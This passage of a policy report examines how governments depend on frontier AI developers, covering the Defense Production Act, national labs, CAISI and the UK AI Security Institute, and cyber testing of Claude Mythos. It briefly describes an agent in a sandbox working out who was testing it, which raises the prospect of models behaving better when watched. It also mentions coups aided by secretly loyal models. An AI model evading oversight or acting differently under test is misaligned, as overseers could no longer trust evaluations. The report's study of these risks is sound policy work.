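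The committees also write that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. They say this disproves the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. The gap is still close to six months, but a model that far behind the frontier can now do serious damage, and anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

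Chinese developers may not keep sharing their models freely. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A downloaded copy would keep working, but its users would get no more free improvements.

The committees' report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want an American open-weight initiative, which would do the most to reduce dependence. A separate bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source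 AI race*).

The United States already has some suppliers of open models. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Reflection, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, switched its focus from coding agents to open models in October 2025. But a company that gives away its weights has fewer ways to recover the cost of training them, so an American initiative would probably need public money for years.

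### Compelling a company

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Title VII includes the power to collect information, which President Biden used to make developers report on their safety tests.

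Defence Secretary Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026 but never used it, so no court has decided whether it could have worked. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between the demands Hegseth might have made.

The easiest option under the Defense Production Act would have been to put the government's requests to Anthropic ahead of other customers', but this wouldn't have helped because the Pentagon wasn't waiting for access to Claude. Agencies regularly use the Act this way, including for software, and it could help if Anthropic were short of computing power.

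The government wanted Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, and Rozenshtein thinks both sides had a case under the Defense Production Act. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model, with the same weights, on different terms, since the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could argue that its limits were part of the service and that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, since regulations generally let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government.

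A demand to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague laws, and it used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The developer could also object on free speech grounds if training a model counts as an editorial choice.

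The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on a much weaker law than the Pentagon would have, so the Pentagon would have started from a better position.

Even a court victory might not have produced a good model. If officials depend on a developer's engineers to know whether retraining has worked, they can't easily tell a sincere failure from a half-hearted effort, whereas they can check whether a factory has delivered 10,000 shells.

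According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential before controlling how it is distributed in the civilian market, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. If this test applied to Claude, it would have been hard to pass while OpenAI and Google were offering the Pentagon rival models.

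In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the Defense Production Act's Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This may restrain presidents less than it seems to, since dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September, but *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a new use on 22 October. Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

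For AI, subsidies may be more useful than compulsion. The government could use them to pay for secure data centres or perhaps an American open-weight model, and the companies involved would take part willingly.

### Building in national laboratories

A government that trained its own models would learn things about how they work that it can't learn through contracts. The closest American attempt is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform, and to use it to train AI models for science. He gave the department until 21 August 2026 to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem.

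The Genesis Mission works with the developers and isn't an attempt to replace them. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations to support the mission, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The mission's models are meant to help with scientific problems such as fusion and new materials. A model that predicts how an alloy will crack can't do other government work, such as drafting a supply order.

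A government can depend somewhat less on a developer by running the developer's model on its own computers. In 2025 OpenAI gave Los Alamos National Laboratory the weights of one of its reasoning models to run on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. The government controls the machine, and its scientists can study how the model behaves, but OpenAI trained the model and would have to train its successor.

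The largest announced system for the laboratories is Solstice, at Argonne near Chicago, which is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each has about two and a half times the computing power of an older H100, Solstice would equal 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, so Solstice would have about 15 per cent of the computing power OpenAI already had.

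A government AI laboratory would be expensive but affordable. In December 2025, Anthropic had computing power equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Renting that much at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost the government about $21 billion a year (1.2 million × $2 × 8,760 hours). Anthropic uses much of its capacity to serve customers, so a government laboratory could manage with less, but it would also have to pay for staff, data and security.

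| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, as of February | $175–185 billion |
| Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, as of January | $115–135 billion |
| The Pentagon's Defense Production Act request for fiscal 2027 | $30.4 billion |
| Anthropic's fundraising round of February 2026 | $30 billion |
| Imagined government effort at Anthropic's 2025 scale, computing only | $21 billion a year |
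| The Energy Department's Office of Science, fiscal 2026 | About $8.4 billion |

The imagined effort would cost two and a half times the budget of the Office of Science, which pays for much of the laboratories' research. But it would cost only about 2 per cent of annual US defence spending, which is roughly $1 trillion. The Pentagon has requested more than the effort would cost under the Defense Production Act, for things such as chemicals, minerals and missiles. Congress could therefore pay for a frontier laboratory if it wanted one. Alphabet and Meta will spend much of their money on serving customers, so their totals overstate what it costs to develop a model.

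Researchers would be harder to get than money. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so the laboratories can pay more than the civil service, but not as much as OpenAI pays its best researchers. A new team would also start without the developers' unpublished methods, and its first models would probably be well behind the developers' models.

A government model two years behind the frontier might be acceptable if the aim were to gain expertise. Engineers who had trained such a model would be much better at questioning a supplier than officials who had never trained one. An effort a tenth the size of the imagined one would cost about $2 billion a year for computing, less than the $2.3 billion the Pentagon requested for Maven and its related system.

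### Public stakes and a joint project

The Trump administration has bought shares in companies it considers strategically important. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths for magnets. In August the government took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. That stake gives it little control, because it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions.

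A stake in a leading developer would cost more and might achieve even less. Grogan reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. A 10 per cent stake would have cost $38 billion then, more than the whole Defense Production Act request, and the company's revenue has grown greatly since. The founders and the trust would still have held the important votes.

A special share, often called a golden share, would cost a government much less than buying a developer. Britain holds one in BAE Systems, its largest arms maker, and uses it to limit foreign ownership and require a British chief executive. A government could use such a share to stop a developer from moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer, but not to make its researchers stay.

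Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, and eventually bring the remaining projects into the joint one. Access to scarce chips would give companies and countries a reason to join. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state.

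The proposal assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power. Belfield describes a possible training run in 2030 that would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 and five gigawatts of electricity, after a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made training cheaper.

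Grogan thinks this has already happened, and cites DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. That figure is misleading because, according to DeepSeek's technical report, it covers only the final training run of the underlying model and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Grogan's better example is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. If methods now matter more than size, a state could afford to train a model without allies, but it would depend even more on the people who know the methods.

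### Britain, France and China

Britain has world-class AI researchers but no frontier developer of its own, since Google owns the London company DeepMind. The British government has signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and funds the AI Security Institute, whose experts test their models.

Testing models through the institute is a cheap way for Britain to rely less on developers for knowledge about them. The institute has cost about £66 million a year, less than a frontier developer may spend on one training run. But Britain still can't replace the models it tests. Its most powerful public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 strength, about a third of one per cent of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind has. The Ministry of Defence also relies on Palantir, and awarded it a contract worth about £240 million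 in December 2025 without a competition.

France can buy from a domestic developer. On 8 January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris company Mistral. All the armed services, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, can use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep using those models if the company failed.

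Mistral gives French officials a supplier that is subject to French law and wants defence work, but its models are not the strongest. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, while Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month. Mistral also has American investors and trains on Nvidia's chips, so France has moved part of its dependence from the developer to the developer's investors and chip supplier.

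A dispute like Anthropic's would look different in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract. Since 2023, the French state has had broader powers to make companies put defence orders first.

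China directs its companies far more closely. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and state bodies hold 1 per cent stakes, which can come with a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers withstand heavy losses. Beijing has told developers to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned in 2026 that the Communist Party can use the developers' AI systems directly.

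A Chinese developer could hardly publish a list of forbidden military uses and sue the defence ministry. But state control hasn't given China the best models. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that experts generally put China about seven months behind the United States. American limits on chip exports probably explain much of this gap, so the gap doesn't prove that state control slows research.

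A government's influence over a developer doesn't guarantee that the developer can do what officials want. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, and DeepSeek had to delay the model.

### When the developer is foreign

A government that depends on a foreign developer also depends on that developer's government. Constantin reports that in June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. Anthropic had no dispute with India. Indian users couldn't vote for the officials who gave the order and had little chance of changing it in an American court.

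Restricted models make dependence on a developer worse. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave access to eleven named partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. A French bank without access that ran the same software had to rely on others to find and fix the flaws before an attacker exploited them.

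Britain's AI Security Institute also got to test the model. This suggests that technical expertise can win a country access it couldn't demand, although Britain's close intelligence relationship with the United States probably helped. Permission to test a model is much narrower than the right to use it for defence.

Even this access may depend on rules that foreign officials can't read. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an American framework for advanced models that the Trump administration hadn't published by October. Among other things, it leaves open whether developers may share the models with foreign governments at all.

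Many countries therefore have to choose between closed American models and open Chinese ones. The US government can cut off access to an American model at any time, whereas the Chinese government can't take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. But the ministry may never find out what is wrong with the Chinese model. A small country could reasonably use both for different jobs and keep the Chinese model away from anything secret.

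### The case for some dependence

Most of these options assume that a government should be able to use AI without anyone's permission. A serious objection is that rulers' need for other people's cooperation has always been a check on their power, because those people can refuse. A president needs analysts to spy on opponents and soldiers to stay in power illegally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace many of those people and so remove this check.

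Grogan likes open weights because nobody can take them away from the government that holds them. This is a problem for citizens who distrust that government. A developer that can refuse the government restores part of the check on its power, but it can't withdraw open weights the government already holds.

This is a weak check, however. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved most of its work to other companies within about six months. Developers are also unelected, and Davidson and colleagues worry as much about company leaders, who could use their best models to seize power or build secret loyalties into the models they sell. A country that relied on its AI companies to restrain its government would also need a way to restrain the companies.

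A joint project of the kind Belfield describes could provide a different check, since several countries would have to agree on how to use the models. A national project could provide part of this check by giving courts and congressional committees their own access to records of how the models are used. Without such checks, a president with exclusive control of the strongest models would face fewer obstacles than one who has to buy them.

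These worries apply mainly to supply, because a developer's power to refuse comes from controlling access to its model. Citizens gain very little protection when officials don't understand a model or when a unit can't work without it. A government can therefore train its own experts and practise switching models without much weakening the check that a developer's power to refuse provides. It should be more careful about steps that would leave nobody outside the executive branch able to refuse it.

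## How governments learn about frontier AI

Most officials who deal with AI have to choose models, test them or supervise their use, but will never train one. A government that can't do these jobs has to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do.

### What officials need to know

Suppose a company offers a ministry an AI tool that catches 95 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of the ministry's million files are malicious, the tool will find 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless files, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real. The ministry can spot this quickly if its staff know to ask how rare malicious files are, but otherwise it may sign the contract without realising the problem.

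Testing takes rarer skills. A tester has to design tasks that resemble the real work and decide how much time and computing power to give the model. If the model fails, the tester has to work out whether the model or the software around it is at fault.

Supervisors need to know which version of a model is running, what their staff no longer check themselves, and which records would show that something had gone wrong. A contracting officer can learn enough from a short course and access to an expert, but becoming a good tester takes years of practice.

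### Staff and budgets

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, inside what is now its science and technology department. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for the institute, on top of its existing budget of about £66 million a year, but does not specify how many years the extra money covers.

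The American equivalent, CAISI, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

CAISI's budget can pay for few experts. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, gives $195,200 as the top of the general federal pay scale in 2025. CAISI could pay 51 people at that rate if it spent its whole budget on salaries. The paper puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000, and CAISI could pay 20 people at that rate.

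CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to stop releasing reports on what leading models can do. Such reports could help attackers, but without them, contracting officers in other departments and members of Congress learn nothing from tests the government has already paid for.

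In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had happened.

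Congress may increase the budget. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, a little more than Britain has been spending, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

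Defence offices publish less about their AI staff. Nearly everyone in the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists within the CDAO, resigned in spring 2025. Hegseth's cuts left the weapons-testing office with about 46 government staff. The National Security Agency employs many more technical people, but their number is secret. The Pentagon has no comprehensive data on which AI specialists are leaving or why, according to ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*.

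### Hiring people directly

To fill an ordinary federal job, an agency writes a description, assigns a grade that fixes the salary range, and advertises the post on a government website. Personnel staff rank the applicants under set rules, and managers interview those at the top. The person selected gets a provisional offer and then goes through a background check. The average federal hire took about 100 days in 2023, and a Top Secret clearance can add more than six months.

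ARI follows two invented candidates through the government hiring system. Maya has a degree in data science, two years' experience building machine learning models and an internship at a defence-related laboratory. A mid-tier technology firm offers her $145,000 a year, plus shares and a signing bonus. The Pentagon advertises a data scientist job at $55,000. She applies anyway because she wants to serve. After hearing nothing for more than five weeks, she accepts the firm's offer because she has student loans to repay.

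Spencer, a Navy sailor, taught himself to program while deployed and built a maintenance tool that saved his command thousands of hours. The Navy created a robotics speciality in 2024, but sailors could transfer into it from only seven occupations, and his wasn't one of them. To move into a civilian AI job at headquarters, he would have to leave the Navy, earn a degree and go through a hiring process that alone may take over a year.

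Higher pay would help Maya but not Spencer, whose employer already has access to Spencer's skill but no way to use it. Both cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common either problem is. Maya's case is also fairly harsh because she enters at a low grade, without a master's degree or a special pay rate.

Until 2028, agencies can use direct-hire authority to fill technical AI jobs, which lets them skip most of the ranking procedure. Salvador and colleagues accept that this makes it easier to choose a candidate, but say that attracting good candidates is the harder problem.

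Bonuses don't close the pay gap either. An agency can normally add up to 25 per cent of salary, so an engineer on $195,200 could earn $244,000. A further $10,000 award would bring the total to $254,000, but federal law caps it at $250,600, about half the industry median. The personnel office can lift the cap for a few critical positions. New recruits may also have to sell their shares in AI companies, which can cost them more than the cut in salary.

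Salvador and colleagues also blame diversity programmes for putting experts off, but their evidence is weak. They cite a survey in which only 47 per cent of federal workers thought their workplace recognised differences in performance, and a rigid pay scale could explain that result just as well.

### Borrowing people

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow staff from universities, state governments, some non-profits and federally funded research centres. The agency and the lender agree on the work, its length and how to split the cost. The expert can stay on the lender's payroll, so a professor can earn more than the federal pay scale allows. Assignments last up to two years and can be extended to four.

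The act doesn't cover companies, which is a serious gap now that they employ most of the people who have trained frontier models. The Pentagon has had a separate staff exchange with private firms since 2017, and Salvador and colleagues want other agencies to have one for AI. A visiting engineer whose employer sells to the host agency would have a conflict of interest.

The US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office announced in December 2025, is a larger attempt to bring in outsiders temporarily. It recruits cohorts of 1,000 fellows for technical jobs lasting one or two years. The office advertises and recruits centrally, and most large agencies are due to get teams of 30 to 40, led by managers from the private sector. More than 35,000 people filled in a form to express interest in the first month, or more than 35 for each place, though this is a much smaller commitment than moving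 to Washington for a job.

Agencies must pay the fellows' salaries from their own budgets. Salvador and colleagues suggest that Congress pay a third, which would be $50 million, or $50,000 per fellow. That implies a salary of about $150,000, almost three times what the Pentagon offers Maya. This funding might determine whether a small agency takes part. But fellows leave just as they learn how an agency works, and the administration closed 18F, a permanent team of government software specialists, nine months before it announced the programme.

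The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes seven crises that could occur within two to five years, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or a military system failure that escalates a conflict. The government would need specialists within days, but its hiring system takes months.

The institute's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Agencies would first list the AI security experts they already have and work out which skills are missing. The government would then recruit people with those skills from companies, universities and non-profits, and give them security clearances in advance so that they could start work almost at once in a crisis. The institute also wants standby contracts with outside organisations that the government could activate immediately.

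Salvador and colleagues propose a more routine Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. They suggest $100 million for a Pentagon pilot, including pay and security clearances. If 100 reservists each served the full 130 days, they would supply 13,000 working days, the equivalent of about 52 full-time posts. If each served two working weeks, they would supply the equivalent of four posts. A reserve would therefore help most in a crisis and only a little with everyday testing.

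It could also fail when the government needed it most. After a major cyberattack, the best security engineers at Google or OpenAI would be busy defending their own companies. University researchers would be easier to call up, but fewer of them know how the newest models work inside.

### Teaching officials and legislators

Most officials need training in AI. The AI Training Act of 2022 required the White House budget office to set up AI training for federal employees who buy and manage technology. The General Services Administration has run courses with Stanford and other universities, and thousands of people have enrolled. Since 2022, Stanford has also brought congressional staff to its campus for a few days of lectures and discussion with researchers.

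Legislators especially need teaching about frontier AI because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work, and a fellowship called TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. Either can help staff spot a loose definition in a defence bill.

Attendance figures are poor evidence that a course for officials works. A better check would be to give them, before and after the course, a mock AI contract that omits terms on tests, updates and what happens when the supplier leaves. If they notice omissions afterwards that they missed before, the course has taught them something useful.

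### Testing models before release

Under a testing agreement, a developer gives government evaluators access to a model before the public can use it. The developer often supplies a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that the evaluators can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The evaluators report their results, and the developer may fix a flaw, add a filter or delay the release. Because the agreements are voluntary, the developer doesn't have to act on the results.

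CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems.

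The British institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates what evaluators learn. Anthropic, which announced the model on 7 April 2026, gave the institute early access. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that the institute could compare Mythos directly with older models because it had used the same tests of cyber skills since 2023.

The institute used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range.

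*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

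Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. A tester who had built the test range would know how weak its defences were, but an official who read only the headline figures might conclude that the model could break into any ministry.

A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

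Little is public about what Anthropic changed because of these tests. It had already restricted access to Mythos when it announced the model, and the version the institute tested in May was better at attacking networks. Tests of a product's own security lead to visible changes more often. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

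The British government could use the Mythos results regardless of what Anthropic did. The Decoder reported that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published joint advice for defenders. The institute stressed familiar precautions such as installing updates promptly, limiting access and keeping good logs.

Repeated testing also helps officials to plan. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Pentagon security approval can take 18 months. In that time, attackers' models would become nearly five times as capable at the first rate and about 14 times as capable at the second. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time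 jump.

Some of the lessons are about testing itself. In April the AI Security Institute ran an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who its own operator was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. This matters because a model might behave better when it detects signs of a test. A team that had only read about sandboxes would probably not have known to check what an agent could discover from inside one.

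### The American framework for advanced models

The United States has begun to build a second testing system around the National Security Agency. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The government asks developers for access to any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected partners.

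The agency's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, including ones run by MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, to assess models first and leave the decision to officials. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

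They depend on the Pentagon's sponsorship, so they could be trusted to report that a developer had exaggerated, but might find it harder to say that the Pentagon had bought the wrong model. Liu's proposal would still add a second group of experts, though it would also cause some delay.

The White House finished its framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. The test questions should be kept secret for good reason, since developers could train models to pass them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules for choosing trusted partners, which Liu wants NIST to publish.

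### What universities can and cannot do

Universities train future experts and can also give governments independent judgement. Their researchers can publish results that embarrass a supplier or a minister, and most have no contract to lose. Some take company money, though, so their independence varies.

The main weakness of academic researchers is their limited access to models. They usually test a model after its release, through the same interface as any customer and with all its safeguards on. A developer can also close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms by probing for flaws. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing. Universities have a good reason to work with government institutes, which get access to models earlier.

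Computing power is the other shortage. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives American researchers and students access to computers, data and software. In June the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would put it into law. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. A new centre at the National Science Foundation is meant to widen access further (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

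Federal funding decisions may make it harder for the government to learn about frontier AI. Federal research funding as a whole is due to fall in 2027, although the government has pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A university that loses a biology laboratory and gains computing time may have fewer people who can judge whether a model's biological advice is dangerous.

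Public research can also come to depend on the developers it is meant to examine. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits will let scientists do far more than the public money alone would allow, but they would be expensive to replace if the lab lost them in a dispute with either company.

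### Which recommendations governments have adopted

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published its proposals in a November 2025 paper by Egan and colleagues, and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) published its own in March 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) focused on emergencies.

| Recommendation | Proposed by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Establish CAISI in law | AFPI | A House committee approved a bill in June |
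| Give CAISI more money | CNAS, AFPI | Still $10 million a year; the bill would authorise $20 million |
| Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks | CNAS | The National Security Agency has the main role in classified cyber tests |
| Plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing fails | CNAS | Testing is voluntary, under an unpublished framework |
| Have Congress help to fund the Tech Force | AFPI | The programme exists, and agencies are responsible for the salaries |
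| Create a reserve of outside experts | IAPS, AFPI | Still a proposal |

The administration has moved fastest where it could act without Congress, as with the Tech Force and the classified tests. The proposals that would build lasting expertise mostly need money or legislation. Better funding for CAISI has unusually wide support, from a think tank close to President Trump, both parties on the House science committee, and OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests. Egan and colleagues also want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. This would cost the government very little, and whistleblowers could tell it things that no developer had agreed to share.

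## How developers learn what national security requires

Developers know how their models behave in general, but they know much less about the people who try to misuse those models or the soldiers who rely on them. They can learn some of this by asking, but much of the rest is secret, and better engineering doesn't help a company learn it.

### What a company cannot find out alone

A developer can see odd chemistry questions from an account, but it doesn't have the intercepted messages that show who owns the account, and it doesn't know that the owner's weapons programme is stuck on one particular step. It might therefore mistake a question about that step for homework.

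The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. If a model gives a fluent answer about shaping a metal, its engineers can't tell whether it would help someone build a bomb, because they aren't allowed to know the right answer.

Developers may also misjudge what happens after a model responds. Before a planned air strike, analysts normally identify the target, specialists estimate the likely harm to civilians, and a military lawyer advises the commander who decides. An engineer who has never seen this process may assume that the model's suggestion goes straight to a pilot, or that the lawyers check far more than they have time to. Either mistake could lead the company to ask for the wrong safeguard.

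An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so a crew using a model for missile defence needs to know beforehand what it will and won't do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a meeting in January at which the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. An official said Dario Amodei offered to work it out over the phone. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Whichever account is right, a joint exercise would have been a better way to settle what Claude would do than a conversation between executives and officials.

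### The nuclear safeguards project

The best-documented case of a developer learning from a security agency began in April 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, started testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes this as red teaming, in which experts try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic believed the test was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

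After a year of tests, the two sides built a classifier, a separate AI program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Each side had information it couldn't hand over: NNSA had weapons secrets, and Anthropic had its users' conversations. Anthropic explains how they worked around this:

1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
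2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were dangerous (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations, like the ministry's hypothetical file scanner, would have had a 45 per cent chance of getting all 80 right. The perfect score on harmless prompts therefore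 doesn't rule out many false alarms in real use, where hardly any conversations are dangerous.

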